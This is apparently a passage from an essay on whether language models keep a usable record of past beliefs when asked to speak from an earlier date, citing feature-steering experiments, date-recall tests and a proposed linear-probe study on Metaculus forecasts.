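On the prediction-market questions, amplifying and suppressing features did not reliably change the answers. Merchant and Levy suspect that the models' weights may not contain what people expected at the time. If so, removing the real outcome would still not let the model recover the outcome the market favoured.

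### A missing record or an unused one

All these failures can be explained in two ways. They suspect that a modern model has no clean record of past beliefs, because later text has overwritten it or mixed with it. The other possibility is that the model has this record but doesn't use it reliably when instructed to.

Speaking from a past date takes two skills, and the evidence differs between them. One is leaving out what came later, which mostly requires knowing when things happened. Models often know this. Llama could date all 900 events in the recall test, and more than half of its failures disappeared when it restated the date and recalled relevant facts before answering. Prompts, self-checks and training on critiques all help, which is good evidence that models have information they fail to use.

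The model must also supply what people believed instead. Ignoring everything it knows about nutrition and beriberi won't lead it to the fungus once blamed for the disease. Well-known mistakes are easier, because historians have described them. A modern model can learn from Ferguson-Smith's history that biologists of 1940 believed humans had 48 chromosomes. But few people write histories of what forecasters thought in January 2023 about a ceasefire that never came, and later accounts of that year tend to focus on what did happen. A missing record is a more plausible explanation for errors in such cases, and GPT-4o's share prices fit it well. Learning about the past from later descriptions might also explain the caricatures in *Chronologic*, since such descriptions stress what has come to seem strange.

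The evidence that models lack a record of the past is still weaker than the evidence that they have one and don't use it. Merchant and Levy tried only a limited set of features and may have missed the relevant ones. The rise in writing scores from 26 for GPT-4o to over 70 for recent models suggests that much of the past can be recovered from ordinary training text, though the newer models may also have trained on more old books. Even a model that hasn't stored the odds as they stood in January 2023 could work them out from what people knew then, as a historian would.

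The Metaculus questions could help decide between the readings, because the site records what its forecasters thought when each question opened. Researchers could fit a linear probe to predict those early forecasts from a model's activations, then test it on questions where the outcome surprised nearly everyone. If the probe recovered the early forecast even when the model's answer leaned towards the outcome, the model would contain a usable estimate of past opinion, and the problem would be how it responds to instructions. If the probe's predictions matched the outcome instead, that would suggest the model has no record of past opinion, although one could still be present in a form that a linear probe can't read.
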